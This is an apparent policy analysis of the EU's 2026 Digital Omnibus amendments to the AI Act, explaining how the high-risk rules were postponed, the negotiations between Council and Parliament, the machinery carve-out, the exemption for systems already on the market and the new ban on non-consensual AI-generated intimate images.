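The rules for Annex III systems could not have started on the original date. Even if the omnibus had been in force and the Commission had taken its decision on 2 August 2026, the rules would have started in February 2027.

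### Problems with the clock

National officials had asked why the Commission did not simply move the dates. The Commission answered that the first timetable had not allowed enough time for the preparations. With a conditional start, when the rules applied would depend on the support available to companies, and final deadlines for applying them would prevent an indefinite delay.

But the proposal did not define "adequate". It did not say, for example, whether six finished standards out of ten would be enough, or whether guidelines could replace all of them. The slides said that the subjects in the Commission's standardisation request were the ones that needed support, and that guidelines would temporarily stand in for the most delayed standards. The Commission would still have judged what was adequate, and the proposal did not oblige it to take a decision at all.

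A company could therefore have been certain only of the latest possible date. If the Commission had acted sooner, the CV-screening company would have had six months' notice, rather than the 12 months Virkkunen had reportedly suggested in July.

The choice also affected which products the rules would cover. Products already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt, and the Commission proposed to tie that cut-off to the new, movable start date. A CV-screening tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply if the rules had started on 1 September 2027, but would have been exempt if they had started on 2 December. The provider might not have known whether the tool was exempt until spring 2027.

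The proposal also raised a constitutional question, because it left Parliament and the Council without a veto. They can block a delegated act, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend parts of an EU law, but the Commission proposed an ordinary decision instead. It argued that the decision would only confirm a fact, and that the law itself would fix the consequences. That argument is reasonable on paper, but the vaguer the test for "adequate" support, the more freedom the Commission would have had in practice to choose the date.

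Laura Caroli, who worked on Parliament's side in the original negotiations, raised a different objection on the day of the proposal. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (Caroli, 2025), she argued that the countdown gave companies a reason to delay the standards further, because late standards would guarantee them the latest dates. Companies send experts to the committee that writes the standards, so the incentive would have been real. But it would have been weaker than she suggests, because the Commission could have used its own guidelines to start the countdown.

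The standards may have been too slow to affect the start date. At the pace of the first standard, those on bias and data quality would gain legal effect in about September 2027, three months after the last day on which a Commission decision could have started the rules early for Annex III systems. Unless the Commission had accepted guidelines in place of the standards, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 without any decision.

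### Two bills in one package

The Commission published the AI proposal alongside a second, broader bill, COM(2025) 837, which covered the EU's general data protection law, cookie banners, data sharing and the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The press often calls both the Digital Omnibus, but they were separate proposals that Parliament and the Council could adopt at different times.

The most likely reason for the split is the August 2026 deadline. A change to the high-risk dates was useful only if it became law before then, and the Commission wrote into the AI bill that it should enter into force "as a matter of urgency". The data-protection changes had no such deadline. Separating the bills saved time. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* reports that trilogues on the AI bill were under way in spring 2026, when negotiations on the other bill had not started.

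The AI bill also contained a data-protection measure that would let providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Caroli expected a fight over the measure because Parliament had resisted similar wording when the Act was first negotiated.

Nor did the Commission limit the AI bill to the urgent part. Among its 33 sets of amendments to the AI Act, it proposed to:

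- replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy;
- drop the requirement to register Annex III systems that their providers consider exempt under Article 6(3);
- give the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, control over more AI systems;
- extend some of the concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

Caroli thought the Commission had made a tactical mistake by combining the postponement with other amendments. A bill that changed only Article 113 could have passed in as little as a couple of months, she wrote, leaving the other amendments for later. In a combined bill, a dispute over another issue, such as registration, could hold up the postponement. The original rules might then have taken effect in August 2026 and been suspended by the omnibus a few months later. She pointed out that Parliament had needed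 almost nine months to agree its negotiating position on an earlier omnibus about sustainability rules, while the AI bill had little more than eight months to become law. The AI omnibus eventually entered into force only six days before the original rules were due to take effect.

### No impact assessment

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for a major proposal, a report that compares policy options and their likely effects. It did not prepare one for the AI bill, explaining that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

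The second claim is hard to accept. The Commission could have compared its conditional deadline with a fixed new date, a shorter or longer delay, or keeping the original date and publishing guidelines sooner. Governments and companies had publicly suggested some of these options, and within a month of the Commission's proposal, its officials were explaining to member states why they had not chosen fixed dates.

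Caroli also rejected the description of the amendments as technical, because several reopened compromises from the negotiations on the original Act. She was less critical of the missing impact assessment, accepting that the Commission had neither the time nor proper data for one. Most of the high-risk rules had never applied, so nobody could measure their compliance costs or benefits. She added that companies, which usually demand an impact assessment for every proposal, had not complained this time.

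The Commission published the staff working document in place of an assessment. The document summarises the consultations and estimates the savings for business. The proposal's explanatory text says the Commission did not expect the amendments to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. The staff document, however, acknowledges that a later start could delay the Act's benefits for those rights, including protection against discrimination. It calls the delay proportionate, but compares it with only one alternative, no postponement at all.

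## How did Parliament and the Council agree on fixed dates?

In March 2026 Parliament and the Council each replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates. Both chose 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. This left them little to negotiate about the delay, but they nearly missed the August 2026 deadline because they disagreed about whether the AI Act should apply directly to AI in machinery, medical devices and other regulated products.

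### What the governments wanted

Cyprus chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026. On 18 February it sent the other governments its second draft of a common position, which had already dropped the variable start date for the high-risk rules. Twenty-one governments replied in writing, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their replies.

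Most countries that commented on the timetable wanted fixed dates. Denmark agreed with "definitive deadlines" and asked for a quick decision on them. Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Estonia said that companies and public bodies needed time to adjust once the standards existed, and that they could plan only around a fixed date.

Germany gave the fullest explanation. It accepted the Commission's premise that the standards had to come first, but thought a movable date would add complexity and prolong the uncertainty. If the movable date stayed, Germany wanted criteria for what counted as "adequate" support and a role for member states in judging it, since national authorities would supervise the high-risk systems. It preferred a 12-month delay for both groups of systems. Under that plan, new CV-screening tools would have had to comply from August 2027, four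 months earlier than under the final law.

Austria disagreed with the whole approach. It wanted the high-risk duties to start on time and only the penalties to start later, so that authorities could spend the first months giving guidance and ordering corrections. This would have left companies without standards, but it would have kept the cut-off for the existing-systems exemption in August 2026. Every month of postponement lets more products qualify for that exemption, which the other governments did not address in their comments.

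Spain objected to the exemption. The 2024 Act already required providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, and Spain wanted the same deadline for all older high-risk systems. It argued that these systems would otherwise escape effective oversight. Spain described the change as highly desirable but not a red line. The final text still applies the 2030 deadline only to older systems intended for public authorities.

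Denmark also noticed that, as a side effect, the draft seemed to give the Commission more time to publish its guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which were already late. The duty to publish them is in the part of the Act that the draft postponed. Denmark asked for the guidelines at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. The final Article 113 excludes the duty, set out in Article 6(5), from the postponement.

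### A new ban, and less time for watermarks

The Commission had not proposed any new prohibited practices, but Spain wanted to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The idea gained support after users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made millions of such images within days at the start of 2026, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026).

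Finland opposed adding a ban to this particular bill. It warned that anything that complicated the negotiations would push adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026", and said companies and public bodies needed to know their obligations well before then. Belgium supported the ban but said it should not hold up the omnibus. Ireland and Slovenia were also in favour, though Ireland asked for careful drafting and Slovenia wanted to avoid duplicating existing EU laws.

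The governments also disagreed about the Commission's proposal to give providers of existing generative AI systems extra time, until 2 February 2027, to add machine-readable marks to their output. Poland, which in 2025 had proposed postponing other parts of the Act, called the original date of 2 August 2026 its key red line. It argued that online platforms, fact-checkers and regulators needed the marks to detect manipulated content, particularly around elections. Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed the extra time, while Germany wanted a further six months for systems used only in industry. As a compromise, Poland suggested 2 November 2026, with no penalties until February 2027.

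The member states' ambassadors endorsed a common position on 13 March. It included the ban, but they still had to add a last-minute exception, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). The exception would let police generate synthetic child sexual abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

The Council also restored two safeguards that the Commission had wanted to relax. According to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), providers would have a simplified duty to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and could use sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that the Council's position reflected some of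 their concerns.

### Parliament's position

Two parliamentary committees shared the bill, and each appointed a rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's position and leads its negotiations. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represented the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, represented the committee on civil liberties.

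The committees adopted a joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. It contained the same two dates as the Council's text. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the committees supported a delay because key standards might not be ready by August, and they fixed the dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty". Like the Council, they kept a simplified registration duty and added a ban on "nudifier" systems. They also set 2 November 2026 as the deadline for marking AI-generated content, the date Poland had suggested.

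The rapporteurs emphasised different parts of the text. Kokalari wanted rules that did not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". McNamara welcomed a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties" and singled out the ban. A month later, the negotiators were divided over how to treat the products Kokalari had described.

The full Parliament approved the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, Cyprus News Agency reported. The EPP, the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and the Left together hold about 500 of Parliament's 720 seats, so even if all their members voted in favour, dozens of votes must have come from elsewhere, including from groups to the right of the EPP.

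### What the fixed dates changed

Both institutions argued that fixed dates would provide legal certainty. A provider such as the CV-screening company could know by July 2026 that a tool launched in October 2027 would be exempt as an existing system. Without fixed dates, it might have had to wait until spring 2027 to find out.

Fixed dates also took the decision away from the Commission. Germany had objected to letting the Commission alone judge whether companies had enough support. Parliament and the Council had an institutional reason to prefer a date written into the law, because they would have had no veto over the Commission's decision.

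In return, they gave up any chance of an earlier start. This probably mattered little for Annex III systems, because the standards were arriving so slowly. It could matter more for Annex I systems, where a Commission decision as late as July 2027 would still have brought the start forward.

Fixed dates do not protect companies against another delay in the standards. The proposed clock would not have protected them either, because it had latest dates. In recital 40 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council say that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place "in due time", but a recital does not impose a duty by itself. If the standards are late again, only another amendment could move the dates.

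### The talks break down

Negotiators from the three institutions planned their first political meeting for 26 March, the day of Parliament's vote, and aimed to finish by 28 April, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The second meeting began on 28 April and ended without a deal early the next morning, after 12 hours.

Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the dates when the talks stalled. Bracy (2026), in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, identifies the main obstacle as Parliament's demand to move product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act would then not have applied directly to machinery, toys, medical devices and other products. If medical devices had moved, the maker of the diagnostic software would have had to comply only with device law, and its AI duties would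 have depended on how and when the EU amended that law.

Manufacturers had been lobbying for this. A spokesperson for Siemens, the German engineering company, said the reform had to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation". German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also supported looser rules for industrial AI, arguing that existing laws already covered many of the products. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association with an interest in the outcome, said a better deal could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs.

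Opponents thought the change would break up the Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had led Parliament's negotiations on the original law, said it would create "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law in Section A. McNamara, who was negotiating for Parliament, saw the case for reducing overlaps but warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reports that more than 40 civil society organisations had raised the same concern.

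Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, hoped the negotiators would keep the Act's structure, because changing it would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. Such a change could therefore have delayed the standards further, even though the reform was meant to give companies time to wait for them.

Manufacturers' complaint about overlap was reasonable, but the 2024 Act already let them combine the paperwork. A general product law also may not deal with problems specific to AI, such as biased training data. The complaint is stronger in some sectors than in others, and moving all twelve laws at once would have treated lifts, toys and medical devices as if their existing rules covered AI equally well.

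Germany supported Parliament's demand, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, although the Council as a whole and the Commission opposed it. In Parliament, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the breakdown "a German EPP coup together with the far right", while Kokalari blamed the Council and said it needed to show that it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

The new ban may have contributed a little to the failure. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) names the ban's details as the other main dispute, whereas The Next Web (2026) describes the ban as an area of consensus. The accounts are compatible, because both institutions wanted a ban but had not agreed on its wording. Finland had been right that additions to the bill could cause delays. It had mentioned new prohibitions as an example, but most of the trouble came from the product laws.

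### The August deadline

The breakdown left the original dates in force. The omnibus had to be published in the Official Journal in time to enter into force by 2 August. Otherwise, the duties for Annex III systems would begin that day and apply to companies until a later omnibus suspended them.

Negotiators needed a deal well before 2 August, because the votes and signatures still had to follow. The Next Web gave June as the limit. Van Sparrentak said that European companies that "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos". Casovan advised companies that the 2 August deadline still applied, although she thought it unlikely that the talks would continue past June.

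The products in dispute were not due to come under the high-risk rules until August 2027. Failure of the talks would first have hurt providers and deployers of Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, which were not in dispute. Parliament and the Council could have passed the agreed dates in a separate bill and kept arguing about machinery and medical devices. But supporters of the sectoral approach would then have lost most of their bargaining power, since the rest of the bill was less urgent.

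In November 2025, Laura Caroli had warned that combining the postponement with other amendments could delay it. She now said that the dispute risked "torpedoing the AI Omnibus". Her earlier warning had proved largely correct. She had also named registration as one possible source of trouble, but Parliament and the Council both opposed the Commission on that point.

### What each side got

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal early the next morning. The talks took nine hours, Foo reported for Reuters. *AI developers, users see EU agreement on AI Act changes* (Newman, 2026) describes lawmakers as under pressure from the August deadline.

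The table compares the main positions with the result.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Conditional, with latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates |
| Registration of Annex III systems that providers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept in simpler form | Kept in simpler form | Kept in simpler form |
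| Ban on AI-made sexual content | None | Non-consensual images and child abuse material | Non-consensual images | Non-consensual images and child abuse material |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Stay in Section A | Stay in Section A | Move to Section B | Only machinery moves |

The main trade was over which product sectors would stay under the AI Act. Parliament wanted to move all the sectors with their own product laws out of the Act, but secured this only for machinery. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Council kept the other sectors, including medical devices, toys and lifts, under the AI Act.

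Parliament also obtained a provision for those remaining sectors that lets the Commission limit a duty in the AI Act for products covered by a law that protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This is close in principle to what the manufacturers wanted, but someone now has to show for each duty that the protection is equivalent.

The Council's press release, which the EU's diplomatic service reposted in *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), describes the Commission's decisions as "implementing acts". But the published law makes them delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

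The European consumer organisation BEUC criticised both parts of the compromise. According to Köver, it feared that machines whose failure could injure people would escape AI oversight, and that the mechanism gave the Commission a back door for further deregulation. The veto and the equivalence test make the risk of further deregulation smaller than BEUC suggested. The risk to oversight depends on whether the Commission writes the machinery requirements properly and on time.

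The law gives little technical justification for treating machinery differently. In recital 42, Parliament and the Council refer to "the specific nature of machinery" and to possible overlaps between the two regulations. This is hard to reconcile with recital 37, where they write that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". The most likely explanation is political. Germany and its manufacturers had pressed hardest for an exception, and the Council was prepared to grant one only for machinery.

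The ban and the registration duty required less bargaining, since both institutions had supported them before the talks began. They still had to decide when the provider of a general image generator would be liable under the ban. Parliament had wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures. The final text covers systems intended to make the prohibited material and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without reasonable safeguards. It also allows the police work that the Council had wanted to protect. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

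Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance objected that the ban on intimate images protects only "identifiable" people, which she feared would leave loopholes in enforcement. Campaigners did get a definition of the offence based on lack of consent, which experts had long demanded.

The final text keeps the registration duty but weakens it. For example, if the provider of a tool that only spots duplicate job applications considers the tool exempt, it must still enter the tool in the EU database. But it no longer has to summarise its reasons there or list the countries where the tool is available. Italy had opposed both cuts in February, arguing that authorities needed the summary to decide which exemptions to investigate first. Sweden had wanted to abolish the registration altogether. Under the final text, authorities can request the provider's full assessment, but they will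 have less information for deciding when to do so.

The negotiators set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market to start marking AI-generated content, one month later than Parliament had wanted and two months earlier than the Commission had proposed. The Council's press release describes this as a three-month grace period, but it is four months from 2 August, as recital 38 correctly states.

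### From the deal to the Official Journal

On 13 May the Council sent a letter promising to accept Parliament's position if it matched the agreement, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This promise avoided a second reading, for which there was no time. The two committees approved the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

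The full Parliament voted on 16 June. Patriots for Europe, a far-right group, first moved to reject the deal, but its motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Conservatives and Reformists, another group to the right of the EPP, had tabled amendments to exclude research and testing from the Act and to tie the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Parliament did not vote on them because a majority supported the agreed text.

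Parliament then adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Patriots refused to support the compromise and that most French members of Renew and the Socialists abstained. Many opponents of the deal also seem to have abstained. That day, 135 members supported a motion to reject the deal, but only 57 voted against the law itself, although 654 members took part in each vote.

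The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Regulation's footnotes. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it in Strasbourg on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

An EU law enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets another date. For the omnibus, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules were due to start applying to Annex III systems. Parliament and the Council shortened the wait to three days, so the new dates became law on 27 July.

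## Which high-risk duties were postponed, and for which systems?

The omnibus postponed three of the five sections of Chapter III of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, Section 2 sets the requirements for them, and Section 3 lists the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Under the amended Article 113, these sections apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the 2024 Act required, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than it required.

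The CV-screening company's duties on risk management, data checks, the technical file, logging and the quality management system are postponed to December 2027. The retailer's duties to put a trained recruiter in charge, keep logs and tell applicants about the tool also start then. The maker of the diagnostic software and the hospitals that use it have until August 2028 to comply.

Annex I systems originally had until August 2027, so some summaries overstate their delay. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, first gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both groups, but lists the correct dates further down. The European Parliament and Council also give only that date in recital 40 of the omnibus.

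### Old and new dates

The table compares the dates in the 2024 Act with those in the amended one.

| Rule | 2024 Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cut-off for the existing-systems exemption, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cut-off for the existing-systems exemption, Annex I | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
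| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Older AI components of large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) | Unchanged |
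| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for the next row |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Most of the Act therefore kept its timetable. The AI literacy duty kept its original start date but was reworded. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline was extended, and notes that deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, nobody has to go back and mark content generated before 2 August 2026.

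One product can fall under several of these rules. If the CV-screening company added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would already have to make clear to them that they were dealing with a machine, but its duties for the ranking function would not begin until December 2027.

In regulatory sandboxes, companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Hungary had asked for the sandboxes to open only when the high-risk rules applied, because it expected them to be useful mainly to companies with high-risk systems. Member states got one extra year to set up the sandboxes, which should therefore open four months before the Annex III duties begin.

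The omnibus did not postpone the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which were due by February 2026 under Article 6(5). The guidelines are overdue. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a one-page chart, lists the high-risk guidelines among the tasks for August 2027, but the omnibus sets that deadline for different guidelines, on combining the AI Act's paperwork with that of product law.

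### High-risk duties outside the three sections

The general date of 2 August 2026 applies to several other duties for high-risk systems, because the amended Article 113 does not mention the provisions that contain them. Section 5 of Chapter III covers conformity assessment, CE marking and registration. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases an important decision about them on the output of an Annex III system.

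The 2024 Act avoided this problem for Annex I systems because it postponed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever those obligations appeared. The omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of three sections.

Read on its own, Article 86 would already let an applicant the retailer rejected in autumn 2026 demand an explanation of the CV tool's role. Article 43, read the same way, would require the CV-screening company to assess its tool against requirements that did not yet apply. Parliament and the Council are very unlikely to have intended either result.

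National officials asked the Commission about Article 86 in December 2025. In slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission answered that no AI system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act "may already apply", but they have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. The Commission was explaining its own proposal, but its answer also fits the final law, which postponed the same three sections as the proposal text reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025).

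The Commission's reading is probably right. Article 3, the Act's list of definitions, does not define a high-risk system, so the term depends on Article 6, which is in Section 1. The postponement also covers Article 16, which requires providers to carry out the conformity assessment, add the CE marking and register the system.

However, the amended Act does not use the term consistently. The new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Parliament and the Council explain in recital 9 that they wanted providers to be able to do this while preparing for the later rules. If no system is high-risk before December 2027, nobody can use that permission until then. The rejected applicant's lawyer could therefore argue that a system can be high-risk before Article 6 applies.

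The argument would probably fail. Article 4a gives the same permission to providers of all other AI systems, so they lose nothing under the Commission's reading. That reading also fits recital 40's aim of giving companies more time.

Lawmakers had a good reason not to postpone Section 5 and Article 72 as a whole, because both give the Commission preparatory work. Section 5 now requires it to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. Article 72 requires it to publish guidance on monitoring by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. Postponing these provisions could have delayed the Commission's work too, a problem Denmark had noticed with the classification guidelines. That reason does not apply to Article 86, which gives the Commission nothing to prepare. A sentence postponing only companies' duties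 would have avoided the doubt.

Published guidance generally treats the high-risk rules as postponed together. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the whole legal framework for high-risk systems moves to 2027 or 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte names the three sections but does not discuss the duties outside them. The European Commission's updated timeline shows no high-risk duty for companies before December 2027. This guidance does not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. But an authority would struggle to justify fining a company that had relied on the Commission's timeline.

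### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), some products sold before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for this exemption. The cut-off is now the day the duties begin, which differs between Annex III and Annex I systems.

The cut-off for Annex I systems moved back by 24 months, while their duties moved back by only 12. Suppose the medical device company first sold its diagnostic software in October 2026. Under the 2024 Act, the software would have missed the cut-off, and the company would have had to make it comply by August 2027. Under the amended Act, the company can keep selling it unchanged indefinitely, subject only to device law and the AI Act's other rules.

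The new cut-off is not clearly drafted. Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but that chapter has several dates. Its rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and Section 5 has applied since August 2026. The draft that EU governments commented on in February 2026 referred to "Chapter III and corresponding obligations", as did a March draft by Parliament's rapporteurs, published by Table.Briefings (2026). The final law omits "and corresponding obligations", though those words would not have made the date much clearer.

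In recital 39, Parliament and the Council describe the exemption as covering systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply. For the high-risk requirements and duties, that means before the date Sections 1 to 3 start to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte read the cut-off the same way.

### What counts as the same system

When a rule depends on whether a product was on the market by a certain date, EU product law normally treats each item as a separate product. On that approach, a scanner built after the cut-off would have to comply even if it were identical to one sold a year earlier.

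Parliament and the Council rejected this approach in recital 39, where they wrote that the exemption applies to a "type and model" of AI system. If the provider lawfully sold at least one unit in the EU before the cut-off, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, treats this as a clarification of the exemption's scope. An earlier sale in the United States would not count, because the recital refers to the EU market.

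The idea of a product model suits a scanner better than an online service that its provider updates every week, and the recital contains no test for when a new version of a program becomes a new model. The phrase "type and model" appears only in the recital, which can help a court interpret Article 111(2) but cannot override it.

The Act does not define a "significant" change of design either. Under Recital 177 of the 2024 Act, the term is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system has never had a conformity assessment, so the part of the definition about the original assessment cannot apply to it directly.

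Fixing a display error in the CV-screening tool would almost certainly preserve the exemption. Using the tool for promotions as well as hiring would probably end it, because the tool's purpose would have changed. Retraining the model on recent applications is harder to classify, because it might change which applicants the tool ranks highly without changing its purpose or code.

### Four versions of the CV-screening tool

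The table applies the rules to four versions of the tool, all sold in the EU.

| Version | 2024 Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| First sold in November 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| First sold in January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |
| First sold in March 2027, significantly redesigned in 2029 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt until the redesign, then must comply in full |
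| First sold in November 2027, intended for public authorities | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if significantly redesigned |

The November and January versions could be almost identical and compete for the same customers. Only the company selling the January version would have to test it for bias, document it and declare its accuracy, even if copies of the November version were still being sold in 2031. Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a retailer using the November version would have no duty under Article 26 to tell applicants about it. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

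In the redesign example, the company would have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the 2029 version. Under the 2024 Act it would have done one in 2027 and probably another in 2029. A redesign in October 2027 would not have ended the exemption, provided the new version was on sale before 2 December, because only changes from the cut-off date onwards count. A retailer that keeps using the old version after 2029 probably remains exempt, because its system's design has not changed, but the law is less clear on this.

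The omnibus kept the 2024 Act's 2030 deadline for public authorities but enlarged the group of systems that can use it. A tool first sold to city councils in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the 2024 Act, but now has almost three years. One first sold to them in January 2028 must comply immediately under either version. *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, by the compliance-training company VinciWorks, describes public-sector obligations as "pushed further back to 2030", although the 2024 Act already set that date.

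The deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities". A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical file. A tool advertised to city councils clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a tool advertised to all employers does if a council buys it. The Act does not define a public authority, which could leave it unclear whether the deadline covers diagnostic software in public hospitals. Article 27 uses a different term, "bodies governed by public law", for the deployers that must assess effects on fundamental rights. This suggests that "public authorities" may be a narrower group.

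A system can also fall under both annexes. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. The omnibus requires the provider to use the assessment procedure in device law but sets no special date for such systems. Article 113 sets 2 December 2027 for systems classified under Annex III, with no exception for those that are also regulated products. The provider would be safer preparing for that date than for August 2028.

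### Machinery

Besides changing the dates, the omnibus changed which products the high-risk rules cover directly. In the largest change, Parliament and the Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I as part of their compromise.

A warehouse robot might have an AI camera system that stops it when a person comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, if machinery law required an outside assessment, the robot's manufacturer would have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 directly, as well as the machinery rules. Now only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's final provisions. The law firm Cooley says the change resolves an overlap between two sets of obligations.

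The manufacturer will still have to meet AI requirements, but through the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend by delegated act in time for 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

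The warehouse operator may be more affected than the manufacturer. The provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers. Under the 2024 Act, the operator would have had to assign trained people to oversee the robot's AI, monitor it and keep its logs. Other laws require employers to protect their workers, but do not necessarily impose the same duties.

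If the delegated acts are late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machinery in the meantime, because the omnibus has already removed them. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two, so the Commission needs to finish them by about the end of March 2028 to be sure of meeting the August deadline.

It is also uncertain whether older models of machinery will be exempt. Article 111(2) limits only the AI Act, and the new requirements will be in another law. If the Commission does not include a similar exemption, or has no power to do so, a robot built in September 2028 might have to comply even if the manufacturer had sold the same model for years. Machine makers could be worse off than medical device makers in this respect.

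### A narrower definition of "safety component"

An AI system in a lift or a toy is often high-risk only if it is a safety component. The 2024 Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not explain what a safety function was. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

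The omnibus also adds three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b cancels that exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, a product does not count as needing an outside assessment if the law requires one only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

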